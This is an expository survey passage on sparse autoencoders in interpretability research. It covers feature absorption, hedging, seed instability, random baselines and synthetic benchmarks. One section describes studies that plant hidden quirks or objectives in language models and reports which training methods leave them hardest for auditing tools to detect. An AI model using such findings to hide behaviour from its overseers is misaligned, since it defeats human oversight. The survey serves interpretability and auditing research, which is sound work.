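Separate latents can have the lower average total activation if features sometimes occur alone. A colourless square, (1, 0), takes one separate latent with an activation of 1, or two combined latents with a total of 1.41. If a share p of the inputs has both features and the rest have one, the average total is 1 + p for the separate dictionary and 1.41 for the combined one, so the combined dictionary has the lower average only if p exceeds 0.41. An SAE with eight latents can hold both sets and use whichever gives the lower total for each input. Its average total is 1 + 0.41p, lower than with either set alone, so a larger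 dictionary doesn't remove the incentive to learn combinations.

Till (2024) made the general argument in *Do sparse autoencoders find "true features"?* and added that a rare feature may get no latent if a latent for a common combination reduces the loss more. *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models* (2024) tested the idea on a small network with two pairs of features. In one experiment, four of the five SAEs had no latent for any of the true features. Some SAEs still learned combinations when 75 percent of inputs contained only one feature. By the arithmetic above, four separate latents should then give a lower loss, so training probably did not find the best solution.

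Till suggested penalising latents whose directions overlap, but this didn't help in the toy experiments. It couldn't help in the shape and colour example, because the combined dictionary is the separate one rotated by 45 degrees, so the angles between directions are the same in both.

This example is extreme because four features make only four combinations. Ten shapes and ten colours would need 20 separate latents or 100 combined ones, and each combination would be rare. The toy study predicts that SAEs would find the separate features in such cases, but did not test this. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) reports that SAEs learn incorrect features when the number of active latents is wrong, and argues that most SAEs in use have too few.

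### Splitting, absorption and hedging

Feature splitting happens when a larger dictionary replaces one latent with several more specific ones. In Anthropic's first SAE study, a dictionary with 512 latents had one for the word "the" in mathematical prose. A dictionary with 16,384 latents had one for "the" in complex analysis and another for "the" in topology and abstract algebra. Anthropic suggested that the finer latents might be closer to the model's true features. Till thinks it more likely that each one combines "the" with a topic, and that the model may represent the two separately.

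Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, used the first letters of words to look for splitting in SAEs trained on Google's Gemma 2 2B. One SAE had a latent for lowercase "l" and another for uppercase "L". They counted a split whenever adding a latent to a probe's inputs raised its F1 score by more than 0.03, and found more splits in sparser SAEs. Splitting by case does little harm, because both halves are easy to recognise. *DECODE* describes a worse kind, in which two latents respond to different mathematical terms with no discernible boundary between the two groups.

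Absorption is harder to notice. Chanin and colleagues found a latent that seemed to detect words starting with S, with an F1 score of 0.81. It was active for most such words but not for "short", which instead activated a latent that responds to variants of that word. The "short" latent's direction aligned with the probe for "starts with S" only about a fifth as well as the main latent's. But it was about five times as active on "short" as the main latent was on other S words, so it contributed about as much of the S direction. Deleting the "short" latent strongly reduced the model's preference for the letter S, but had no significant effect when they first removed the S component from its direction.

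Using one latent for both features reduces total activation, as in the combination example. "Short" always starts with S, so two separate latents would have a total activation of 2, while a single latent would have 1.41. In a toy SAE with four features, Chanin and colleagues made one feature occur only with another that was five times as common. The latent for the common feature stopped responding whenever the rarer feature was present, so it missed a fifth of the common feature's occurrences. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four perfectly.

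They found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds of publicly available ones, and more of it in wider and sparser SAEs. Their measure probably underestimates the rate, because it counts only cases where the main latents are completely inactive and one other latent clearly takes over. Because of absorption, a latent for deception could look reliable in its most active examples and still miss an arbitrary set of cases.

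Hedging, by contrast, occurs when the dictionary is too small. *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) shows that an SAE with too few latents mixes correlated features together. In its simplest case, one latent has to represent two features at right angles. The first is present in 25 percent of inputs, and the second appears only in a fifth of those. If we ignore the constants b_enc and b_dec, a latent for the first feature alone leaves an average squared error of 0.05, because it misses the second feature in 5 percent of inputs. Tilting the latent's direction to about (0.97, 0.23) adds a small error when the first feature appears alone, but lowers the average to 0.038. The trained SAE similarly mixed in the second feature at about a quarter of the first one's strength.

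In this case, the reconstruction error causes the mixing, and a stronger L1 penalty does not prevent it. Features that tend not to occur together also mix, but with a negative sign.

Chanin and colleagues measured hedging in language models by adding 64 latents to a trained SAE, continuing training, and checking how far the old latents' directions moved along the new ones, beyond what random directions would give. In SAEs for Gemma 2 2B with 128 to 65,536 latents, hedging fell sharply as the number of latents grew, but it never reached zero. In another case they added a single latent, which came to respond to style sheets in web pages. The old latent that lost the most of the new latent's direction responded to "rel", an attribute used mainly to link style sheets.

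A larger dictionary therefore reduces hedging but increases absorption. Matryoshka SAEs have the same trade-off, because their small inner dictionaries prevent absorption but are prone to hedging. Chanin and colleagues gave each inner dictionary's loss about 0.75 times the weight of the next larger one's. SAEs trained this way beat both standard and ordinary Matryoshka SAEs on several benchmarks, though the researchers don't expect one weighting to balance hedging and absorption for every feature.

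### Agreement across random seeds

If SAEs found the features a network uses, training one twice should give the same features. Paulo and Belrose (2025) tested this in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* by changing only the random seed, which sets the SAE's starting weights. They paired the latents of two SAEs one to one and compared each pair by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. They counted a latent as shared if its encoder weights and decoder direction each had a similarity of at least 0.7 with those of the same partner.

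Only 30 percent of latents were shared between training runs for Llama 3 8B, with 131,000 latents, compared with 42 percent for the much smaller Pythia 160M, with about 33,000. Even with nine SAEs for Pythia, about 35 percent of one SAE's latents appeared in none of the others. The shared fraction fell as the dictionary grew. Many of the unshared latents still had clear descriptions, such as abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, so a single run probably misses many interpretable directions. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE usefully divides up the activation space but doesn't give a complete list of the features the model uses.

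Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs, each with 16,384 latents, on one layer of GPT-2. For every latent, they counted how many of the other runs contained a decoder direction with a similarity of at least 0.7 to its own. This is a looser test than Paulo and Belrose's, which also compares encoder weights. On average, a latent reappeared in about 75 percent of runs, but most latents reappeared either in nearly every run or in almost none. The table shows results for several designs, where "stable" means reappearing in at least 95 percent of runs and "unstable" in at most 5 percent.

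| SAE type | Average active latents | Variance explained | Stable latents | Unstable latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| BatchTopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.3% | 9.7% |

The unstable latents contributed less to the model's predictions. Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many unstable latents as stable ones, to compensate for their being active less often, but removing the stable ones still harmed predictions much more. Unstable latents tended to respond to fragments of words, capital letters or punctuation, while stable ones more often responded to phrases and broader categories of meaning. More training improved stability only up to a point, and about 8 percent of latents were still unstable after 10 billion tokens (words or pieces of words).

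The spaces these latents covered were similar from run to run, so the latents were not simply noise. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this with artificial data in 32 dimensions. Eighty features had directions of their own, while another 20 lay in one plane. SAEs recovered the 80 almost perfectly, but latents for the 20 reappeared in only about a quarter of runs. An SAE can find the right plane and still divide it up differently each time. This may explain much of the instability in language models, but the experiment doesn't prove it explains all of it.

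Stability alone is not evidence of correctness. In the shape and colour example, the L1 penalty favours the same four combinations in every run, so the SAEs could match perfectly across runs and all lack a latent for shape. The ReLU SAEs trained with that penalty are the most stable in the table.

### More data and reproducibility

In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) varied the amount of training data instead of the seed. They compared SAEs trained on 5, 25 or 50 million tokens with SAEs trained on 500 million. The table gives the share of latents for Gemma 2 2B that matched the larger run, by the strict standard Paulo and Belrose used.

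| Training tokens | ReLU | BatchTopK |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 28% | 2% |
| 25 million | 41% | 17% |
| 50 million | 47% | 29% |

With 5 million tokens, reconstruction was already close to that of the full run, but only 2 percent of the BatchTopK latents matched. One latent in a small run responded to medical words, especially about cancer, while its closest counterpart in the full run responded to mathematical expressions and code. Good reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that another run would find the same latents.

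The choice of data mattered as well as the amount. Ghosh and colleagues found that picking activations to be as different from each other as possible, rather than at random, raised the scores of the latents' automatic descriptions in 79 percent of comparisons but made reconstruction worse.

They also prove that, as datasets grow, SAEs trained on different amounts of data converge to the same latents, under conditions that include training coming close to the best solution and that solution being unique apart from the order of the latents. More data can't make the best solution unique if it isn't already.

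### When a sparse dictionary is identifiable

Suppose first that we already know the dictionary and want to know which latents produced an activation. *Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency* (2025) gives a classical condition for a unique answer. If two different codes with at most m active latents produced the same activation, subtracting one from the other would give a combination of at most 2m directions that adds up to zero. The spark of a dictionary is the smallest number of directions that can cancel in this way. If

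spark > 2m

then no two such codes exist, and the answer is unique.

The three directions at 120 degrees add up to zero, and no two can cancel, so their spark is 3. The condition guarantees a unique code when one feature is active, but not when two are, since w₁ + w₂ = −w₃. An SAE would rule out the code −w₃ because its activations can't be negative.

Calculating the spark of a large dictionary is impractical, so researchers use substitutes such as low coherence, meaning that no two directions are very similar. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) says it is poorly understood whether SAEs learn dictionaries that meet such conditions. Feature splitting tends to raise coherence, because the resulting latents often have similar directions. The paper also suggests that the usual, nearly linear encoder may be too simple to find the right code even when the dictionary is known.

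Finding the dictionary itself is harder and requires assumptions about how the features occur. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) describes two recent theorems. The first is that SAEs recover the true features if these are extremely sparse and no two of their directions point partly the same way. The second is that, if features are sparse enough, only the true features minimise an approximate version of the loss. The shape and colour example is far from sparse, since two of its four features are active for every input. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that reconstruction alone can't reliably separate two features that always occur together, so more training can't settle such cases.

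### Features of the data or of the model

Even a unique dictionary might describe the activations but not how the network uses them. Apollo Research's *Activation space interpretability may be doomed* (2025) argues that methods that study activations in isolation are likely to find features of the activations and miss the features the model uses in its computations.

For example, networks B and C in the first section have identical activations, so an SAE can't tell them apart, even though B uses shape and C uses colour.

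The blog post *Are the features learned by the model the same as the features…* gives two hypothetical examples. In the first, a company trains a language model on text that excludes Wikipedia, and a researcher then trains an SAE on the model's activations for text that includes it. The SAE may well find a latent for Wikipedia's citation style, although nothing in the model's training would have led it to develop one. In the second, an SAE trained on a model playing strategy games finds a latent for "strategic deception", while the model uses a broader feature for power dynamics. The latent might detect deception in these games but miss it elsewhere.

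Defenders of SAEs can reply that researchers can train an SAE so that the network gives nearly the same answer when the rebuilt activation replaces the original. For network B, such an SAE doesn't need to represent colour. The L1 penalty even favours the right unit, a latent for squares, because that latent needs an activation of only 1 to produce s = 1, while a latent that also carries colour needs more. For network C, the same training would favour colour.

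This answers the objection for such a simple readout, but less fully for a deep network. Braun and colleagues proved that two networks can produce the same outputs through different internal steps, so an SAE that preserves the output might do so with units that the original network doesn't use.

### Features that are not single directions

SAEs also assume that each feature has one direction and varies only in strength. The days of the week don't fit this well, because they form a cycle. A network can place them around a circle, with day k at

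(cos(360° × k/7), sin(360° × k/7))

Moving two days forward is then a turn of about 103 degrees from any starting day, so going from Saturday to Monday needs no special rule. No single direction can represent this. For example, if we keep only the position along the line through Wednesday, Tuesday and Thursday get the same value.

In a 2025 paper, Joshua Engels and others found such circles for days and months in language models. They grouped SAE latents with similar directions, rebuilt the activations from one group at a time, and examined the shape these formed. They counted a group as a multi-dimensional feature only if it did not break down into independent parts. Changing the position on the circle changed a model's answers to questions such as which day comes two days after Monday.

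An SAE can represent the seven days perfectly with seven latents, one for each day. The angles between the latents' directions still preserve the circle, but a list of descriptions such as "Monday" and "Tuesday" doesn't show it. A continuous cycle, such as the time of day, has no natural points at which to put the latents. One training run might space twelve latents evenly around the circle, and another might shift them all by a few degrees, with the same loss. Paulo and Belrose suggest that SAEs trained with different seeds may approximate such features in different ways. Gerasimov and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Usha Bhalla and others that makes a similar argument about multi-dimensional concepts in general.

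Looking for a group of latents, or the space they cover, may therefore be better than looking for a single latent. In artificial data, Gerasimov and colleagues partly recovered the features that shared a plane by clustering examples in which exactly one unstable latent was active. Comparing spaces across seeds can also show that a region is reproducible even when its individual latents are not.

Neither approach fully determines what a group represents. Suppose a network places the four seasons around a circle, at (1, 1), (−1, 1), (−1, −1) and (1, −1), and that the four combinations of shape and colour have the same activations. If all four points are equally common, the two coordinates are independent, so a test for independent parts would find two separate features in both cases. But the network rotates the activation by 90 degrees to move to the next season, whereas it flips the sign of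 the second coordinate to change only the colour.

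## Testing discovered features against known answers and random baselines

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) always returns a dictionary, even if its latents match nothing the network represents. Researchers have two main ways to check whether they match. They can build artificial activations from features they chose and see whether the SAE finds them, or replace part of the SAE or the network with random numbers and see whether the results get worse.

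### Recovering 3,200 known features

For their artificial test, Korznikov and colleagues drew 3,200 random feature directions in a space of 100 dimensions. Each activation was the sum of about 20 active features' directions, each multiplied by a random strength. In one version, every feature was active in 0.625 percent of examples. In the other, the frequencies had a long tail, as they seem to in language models, ranging from about 6 percent of examples for the most common features to about 3 per million for the rarest. Each SAE had 3,200 latents and a target of 20 active ones, matching the true number of features and the average number active.

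They measured reconstruction by explained variance, the R² defined earlier, with the SAE's reconstruction as the prediction. They measured recovery of a true feature by the cosine similarity between its direction and the nearest latent's. The table gives the share of features recovered, counting a similarity above 0.8 as a close match.

| SAE type | Equal frequencies | Long-tailed frequencies |
|---|---|---|
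| TopK | 99.9% | 43% |
| BatchTopK | 0.1% | 7–9% |
| JumpReLU | Almost none | 7–9% |
| Matryoshka | Almost none | 7–9% |

With long-tailed frequencies, all four designs explained about 71 percent of the variance, so reconstruction did not reveal that TopK had found about five times as many features as the others. Almost all the features they recovered were among the most frequent. With equal frequencies, the three designs that failed still explained about 67 percent of the variance.

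A rough calculation shows how an SAE can rebuild activations from the wrong directions. In 100 dimensions, the cosine similarity between an activation and a random direction typically has a magnitude of about 0.1, but the best of 3,200 random directions reaches about 0.34. Using that direction removes 0.34², or about 12 percent, of the squared error. Repeating this 20 times, each time with the best direction for what remains, leaves 0.88²⁰, or about 8 percent, of the original error. A dictionary of random directions could therefore explain about 92 percent of the variance, more than the 71 percent that the trained SAEs reached. An ordinary SAE does worse because its encoder picks all its latents at once.

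Korznikov and colleagues attribute TopK's success to its hard limit on active latents, which leaves training less room to find alternatives to the true features.

### Correlated and hierarchical features

Features in that test occur independently of each other, which is unrealistic. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) uses a larger artificial dataset with 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, with about 34 features active at a time. Two thirds of the features form trees. A feature in a tree can be active only when its parent is, and only one of a parent's children can be active at once. For example, "golden retriever" requires "dog", and one animal can't be both a dog and a bird. Some features also tend to occur together. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso gave the SAEs only 4,096 latents because they assume that SAEs for language models always have fewer latents than the model has features.

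They tested each latent as a detector for the true feature whose direction it matched best. The best design, Matryoshka, averaged an F1 score of about 0.88. Linear probes trained with labels reached 0.974 on the 4,096 most frequent features, so the activations contained information that the SAEs failed to separate. Every feature in this dataset was built to have a single direction, so these failures can't come from the network representing features in some other way.

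Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also tested Matching Pursuit SAEs, which choose latents one at a time, much as in the calculation above. These had the best reconstruction of any design they tested but recovered the true features poorly. When the features were put into fewer dimensions, so that their directions overlapped more, the Matching Pursuit SAEs explained more variance but recovered the features less well. A better search for latents can therefore improve reconstruction by using accidental overlaps between directions.

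Korznikov and colleagues ran their own four designs on this benchmark and got a different ranking. TopK came first, with an average similarity between true and learned directions of 0.64 at 20 active latents and 0.83 at 100. Matryoshka, which won in Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's tests, came last, with 0.31 and 0.38. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso did not test plain TopK, and they used different training settings and a different measure of recovery. It is unclear which of these differences reversed Matryoshka's position, so one artificial test is weak evidence that one SAE design is better than another.

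The two datasets also differ in how much active features interfere with each other. Suppose an encoder uses the true feature directions and measures each feature by projecting the input onto its direction. An active feature of strength 1 then gives a reading of about 1, plus interference from the other active features. This interference is typically about √(20/100) = 0.45 in Korznikov and colleagues' data and √(34/768) = 0.21 in SynthSAEBench. As a result, about 40 of the 3,180 inactive features in Korznikov and colleagues' data give readings above 1 by chance, twice the number of active features, while almost none do in SynthSAEBench.

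This calculation suggests that a more realistic test wouldn't necessarily be harder, although Korznikov and colleagues argue that it would. Their data are so crowded that a simple encoder couldn't tell which features are active even if it had the right directions. An SAE can still learn those directions, as TopK's near-perfect result when features were equally frequent shows. But the recovery rates of 7 to 9 percent may be due as much to the crowding as to the SAEs.

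### Freezing parts of the SAE at random

Nobody knows the true features of a real language model, so Korznikov and colleagues used random baselines there. If a score measures how well an SAE has learned the model's features, an SAE that can't learn should score much lower. They trained three restricted versions:

- The frozen decoder keeps every latent's direction at its random starting value, while the encoder still learns when each latent should be active.
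- The frozen encoder keeps its weights random, so training can adjust only the latents' thresholds and directions.
- The soft-frozen decoder lets each direction move, but only as long as its cosine similarity with its random start stays at 0.8 or more.

They compared these with fully trained SAEs on four measures, including explained variance, interpretability and probing. In the interpretability test, a language model used each latent's automatic description to predict which of 100 other texts activated it. In the probing test, a classifier had to detect a concept, such as positive sentiment, from the single latent most associated with it. Random guessing scores 0.5 on the probing test.

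The fourth measure tested editing. The researchers used a trained mask to choose some latents, then replaced those latents' activations for "Paris" with their activations for "Tokyo". After a good edit, the model outputs Japan as the country Paris is in but still outputs French as the language spoken there. The score averages success at changing the target fact and success at preserving the others.

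The table gives results for BatchTopK SAEs on one middle layer of Gemma 2 2B, with 73,728 latents and an average of 160 active.

| Version | Explained variance | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The soft-frozen SAE scored 0.88 for interpretability, and the fully trained one scored 0.90. With a frozen encoder, only about 30 percent of latents scored above 0.7.

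No single baseline comes close to trained SAEs on every measure. The near-ties on reconstruction, interpretability and editing come from the soft-frozen version, and only the one on probing comes from completely random directions. Korznikov and colleagues also slightly overstate the result when they say the baselines "match" trained SAEs. They compared fully trained and restricted SAEs across two SAE designs, two layers of Gemma and one of Llama 3 8B, with three training runs each. The fully trained SAEs did significantly better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance and in 41 of 60 on probing and editing.

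How much these results show depends on how random the soft-frozen SAE is. Korznikov and colleagues calculate a chance below 10⁻³¹⁵ that any of its 73,728 random starting directions is close enough to a given feature direction for a latent to reach it in training. The soft-frozen SAE therefore almost certainly can't contain that exact direction, but its latents can get much closer to it than random directions would. A latent that starts at right angles to a feature can rotate until its similarity with the feature is 0.6 while keeping a similarity of 0.8 with its start. Two random directions in the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma's activations typically have a similarity of only about 0.02.

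A stricter limit gives better evidence. Each latent's direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.95 with its starting direction, so its similarity with a feature orthogonal to that start could be at most about 0.31. Explained variance fell to 0.69, but the editing score fell only to 0.68 and the probing score to 0.64. Editing and probing scores therefore depend surprisingly little on whether the latents' directions are right.

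The frozen decoder has a different limitation as a baseline. Its encoder can still learn when each latent should be active, and the interpretability and probing scores depend on that. A good probing score with random directions therefore doesn't mean that a random SAE can find concepts. The frozen encoder is a fairer test for these two measures, and it does worse on both. It still reaches 0.64 on probing, perhaps because, with 73,728 latents, almost any concept will be associated with some of them by chance.

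The editing results from the other layers are little help in judging the baselines. On the later Gemma layer and on Llama, every version, including the fully trained SAEs, scored between 0.48 and 0.53. An edit that changed nothing would score about 0.5, because it would preserve all the other facts but never change the target.

Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, and say they are not rejecting SAEs themselves. They recommend training the three baselines alongside any new design and reporting the gap between them on each measure.

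### SAEs on networks that learned nothing

Another baseline randomises the network instead of the SAE. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained TopK SAEs on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of those models with random weights. As a further control, they gave trained models a new random vector each time a word appeared, so that no word had a consistent representation.

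A language model described 100 latents from each SAE, then used each description to judge whether highlighted words in new texts activated the latent. In the largest model, scores for the trained and random networks overlapped, while the control scored close to chance. In the smallest models, the random networks scored lower than the trained ones.

Random networks do well on this test partly because they still turn each word into its own pattern of activations. A latent that responds only to the word "the" is easy to describe, and no training is needed to produce it. Heap and colleagues checked for such latents by measuring how widely each latent's activation was spread over different tokens:

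entropy = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of the latent's total activation that falls on token i. The entropy is 0 if the latent responds to a single token and 3 if it responds equally to eight tokens. The average entropy rose in later layers of trained models, as expected if latents there respond to more abstract features, but stayed low in random models. So the SAEs found different things in the two kinds of network, but the usual scores didn't show the difference.

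The experiments on untrained image networks showed that a random network encodes many features of its input, and Heap and colleagues accept that the latents an SAE finds in a random network may describe these features correctly. A high score therefore doesn't show that training produced the features, or that the network uses them.

### The dead salmon argument

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) makes the general case for tests like these. Its title refers to a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in the salmon's brain whose activity seemed to predict the emotions in the photographs, because it had tested many places separately without correcting for those that would pass by chance.

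The paper uses "dead salmon" for any case where a full analysis finds an explanation in a system known to contain no relevant mechanism. In its example, a language model with random weights processes 300 film reviews. Some of its activations correlate with whether the review is positive, and a probe predicts this better than chance. Correcting for the number of tests would remove the chance correlations, but the probe's success is harder to dismiss because the random model's activations still carry information about the words in the review.

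The proposed remedy is to compare the trained network with random ones instead of with chance. In the simplest version, one analyses the trained network and n random networks in the same way and calculates

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as high) / (1 + n)

Suppose a probe is right 65 percent of the time on a trained network, and between 60 and 68 percent of the time on 19 untrained networks with random weights. If eight of the untrained networks score at least 65 percent, p is 0.45, so there is no evidence that training made a difference, even though 65 percent is far above the 50 percent expected from guessing.

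The right baseline depends on the claim. Randomising all the weights tests whether a result depends on training. Keeping the trained word representations and randomising the rest tests whether the result was already present in those representations. Replacing the SAE's directions with random ones tests whether the SAE learned anything that the score can detect.

*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) uses SynthSAEBench to test SAE benchmarks. Besides 35 trained SAEs, it includes SAEs with random weights and one made from the true features, which shows what a perfect result would look like. Another control keeps a trained SAE's encoder but shuffles the latents' directions, so that each latent is active on the same inputs but has the wrong direction. If the SAE's score on a benchmark stays the same after the shuffle, that benchmark can't be measuring whether the directions are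 right.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls passing such tests "a low bar", since many incompatible explanations may beat a random network. The SAE in the previous section with latents for red squares and blue circles, but none for squares, would pass easily. A random baseline can show that a score is uninformative, but not which of several good explanations is correct.

### Images that differ in one attribute

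Artificial activations have known features but no recognisable content. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (Klotz, Dantas and colleagues, 2026) instead tested SAEs on concepts that people had labelled in photographs, using activations from the image models CLIP and DINOv2.

For each labelled attribute, such as "spotted breast" in photographs of birds, researchers looked for up to three latents that were active on the images with that attribute. But a latent can pass this test by responding to something that usually accompanies the attribute, just as the "lung opacity" neuron responded to a hospital's markings.

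Klotz and colleagues therefore made pairs of images that differ in one attribute. For a set called synCUB, an image-editing model changed one attribute of a bird, for example its breast pattern from solid to spotted, and kept the rest of the picture the same. For synCOCO, the model removed one type of object, such as an umbrella, from a more complicated scene. A classifier checked the edits, and then people did.

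Their score counts a change as +1 if the latents matched to an attribute switch on, −1 if they switch off, and 0 otherwise:

score = (average change for the added attribute) − (average change for the removed attribute)

Suppose that in 100 pairs the "spotted" latents switch on 40 times and off 5 times, while the "solid" latents switch off 30 times and on 10 times. The averages are 0.35 and −0.20, so the score is 0.35 − (−0.20) = 0.55. The highest possible score is 2, or 1 for synCOCO, where nothing is added.

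The score fell to nearly zero for an untrained SAE and for random activations, so it passes the kind of test that the language-model scores failed. An existing measure of whether each latent responds to similar images was nearly the same for trained and untrained SAEs. Another existing measure, of how well an SAE preserves the similarities between images, was higher for the untrained SAE.

Latents that matched the labels well didn't always respond to the edits. On the bird images, larger TopK dictionaries mostly matched the labels better, up to 2,048 latents, but scores on the edited pairs peaked at a smaller dictionary size and then fell sharply. A larger dictionary has more latents to choose from, which raises the chance of finding one that merely occurs together with the attribute. Klotz and colleagues recommend medium-sized dictionaries. In all their SAEs, the latents matched the labels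 much worse than linear probes trained on the same activations, as they also did in SynthSAEBench.

These edits provide good evidence that a latent follows an attribute rather than something that usually accompanies it. They don't show that the image model uses the latent, because they change the input and not the inside of the network. The test also covers only attributes that people have labelled, so it can't determine whether the remaining latents are meaningful.

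### Board games and planted quirks

Board games also provide some known answers, because the moves of a chess game determine where every piece is. A researcher can therefore check whether a latent is active exactly when there is a knight on f3. Heap and colleagues describe a 2024 study by Karvonen and others, which found that SAEs extracted considerably more meaningful structure from trained chess models than from random ones. With language models, the results for random and trained networks had been hard to tell apart.

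Heap and colleagues suggest that this is because language is already sparse in a meaningful way. A rare word such as "serendipitous" stands for a rare concept, whereas a useful chess concept, such as a knight fork, isn't necessarily rare. It may also matter that a word appears directly in the input, while a knight's position after thirty moves has to be worked out. If so, random networks would be most misleading when researchers look for features that can be read almost directly from the input.

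Researchers can plant a behaviour in a language model and test whether an interpretability method reveals it. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) trained each of 61 models, with about one billion parameters each, to have one of three harmless quirks. Some models made false claims about baking cakes, some favoured Italian food, and some brought up submarines in military contexts. The researchers used seven training methods, adjusted so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often.

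They then tried to discover the quirks with four methods:

- Activation oracles are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations.
- Steering adds the average difference between the altered and the original model's activations, to make the quirk more visible in the output.
- The logit lens and the Jacobian lens translate activations into words.

Success varied greatly with the training method, even though the behaviour was equally strong. Most of the seven methods train a finished model further on examples of the quirk or documents about it. The most realistic method instead works the quirk into the data for one of the model's original training stages, and the resulting models were usually among the hardest to interpret. Quirks were also hard to find in models that learned them by imitating another quirky model's answers. Activation oracles identified the quirk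 in these models 16 percent of the time, compared with 41 percent in models trained on it directly. Szablewski and colleagues suggest that direct training may leave obvious traces because its texts are stylistically unnatural.

Mixing in unrelated training data had no consistent effect on how hard a quirk was to find. In eight comparisons with activation oracles, it made the quirk harder to find in two, easier in two, and about equally hard in four.

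The study provides little direct evidence about SAEs, because Szablewski and colleagues got so little valid signal from them that they left them out of the main results. In a more encouraging earlier experiment, Marks and others (2025) planted a hidden objective in a model, and teams that used SAEs among other tools discovered it. The newer results raise the possibility that such successes depend partly on how the researchers planted the behaviour. A planted behaviour also provides a weaker test than an artificial feature, because the researchers know how the model behaves but not which direction in its activations is responsible.

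### Recovered directions that are never active

Even when a feature's true direction is known, a latent whose direction closely matches it may not detect the feature. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, studied this in a very small artificial network that compresses 32 features into 8 dimensions and represents 22 of the features well. Bal trained two TopK SAEs with 128 latents each, a good one with 4 active latents and a deliberately poor one with 13. For each of the 22 features, Bal found the latent with the most similar direction, presented the feature alone, set the latent to zero, and measured the effect on the network's output.

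In the poor SAE, this had no effect for 17 of the 22 features, or 77 percent, because the latent was never active. According to Bal's abstract, these features had passed a standard test of recovery, a similarity of at least 0.90. But the paper reports only one of the 17 above that threshold, at 0.92, so most were bad matches.

A more carefully controlled rerun gives a fairer estimate. In the poor SAE, 18 features passed the threshold, and for 3 of them (17 percent) the matching latent was never active. In the good SAE, all 22 features passed, and for 2 of them (9 percent) the matching latent was never active. These results come from one training run per SAE and are sensitive to small details, since a different build of the same software changed the poor SAE's counts from 18 and 3 to 19 and 4.

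The inactive latents in the rerun had almost perfect similarity, between 0.986 and 0.9998. In the reference run, all five cases had the same cause. The network had placed pairs of features in opposite directions, for example at (1, 0) and (−1, 0), and the SAE had learned one latent for both, at (1, 0). Bal's similarity measure ignores the sign, so the latent matches both features perfectly. But its activation can't be negative, so it is active only for the feature at (1, 0).

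A simple correction is to keep the sign. The second feature's similarity with the latent is then −1, so it no longer counts as recovered. Korznikov and colleagues' measure already keeps the sign, but Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's measure of direction does not, although their F1 scores would show that the latent misses the feature.

These directions could still control the second feature, even though the latent could never detect it. When Bal forced the latent to a negative value, the output for that feature rose, and it moved between 143 and 310 times as much as the other outputs did on average.

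### What carries over to large models

The exact recovery rates measured on artificial data don't transfer to language models. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso point out that nobody knows how many features a language model has, how strongly they are correlated or how much their directions overlap, and that real networks may have properties nobody has thought to simulate. The general patterns are more likely to transfer. In language models too, Matryoshka SAEs detect concepts well but reconstruct activations poorly, Matching Pursuit SAEs do the opposite, and supervised probes outperform SAEs.

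Whether TopK's advantage carries over to real models is an open question. On Gemma, restricted TopK SAEs scored nearly as well as the fully trained one, as with the other designs. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that TopK's better recovery is an artefact of their simplified data. But in their own results, these scores barely differ between learned directions and nearly random ones, so the near-tie can't show whether TopK's directions are right.

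The random baselines need less extrapolation because researchers ran them on real language models with up to 8 billion parameters. Increasing model size within that range doesn't seem to solve the problem, since the gap between trained and random networks narrowed as the models grew in Heap and colleagues' experiments. These models are still small compared with the most capable ones, and none of these studies reports a test on those.

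Bal tried to repeat the toy study on a published SAE for GPT-2 small, using 83 concepts such as astronomy and beekeeping. The true directions in GPT-2 small are unknown, so Bal estimated each one from eight texts about the concept and eight others, and lowered the similarity threshold to 0.5. Only seven concepts had a latent that met this threshold, too few to estimate a rate, and for one of them the latent was never active. A single latent was the nearest match for eight concepts, including astronomy, cryptography and law, which suggests that either the SAE or the estimated directions failed to separate them.

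Some training methods plant quirks that are easier to interpret than others, but the ranking of methods sometimes differed between OLMo and Gemma models of the same size, so it is unlikely to hold for much larger models. Szablewski and colleagues expect quirks that arise earlier in training to be even harder to find, and behaviours that nobody planted may well arise early.

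## What similarity between inputs says about their features

Researchers can also compare inputs in pairs by measuring how similar the network's activations are. Any two photographs have many things in common, so if they produce nearly the same activation, that alone doesn't show which of these the network represents.

### Similar in what respect?

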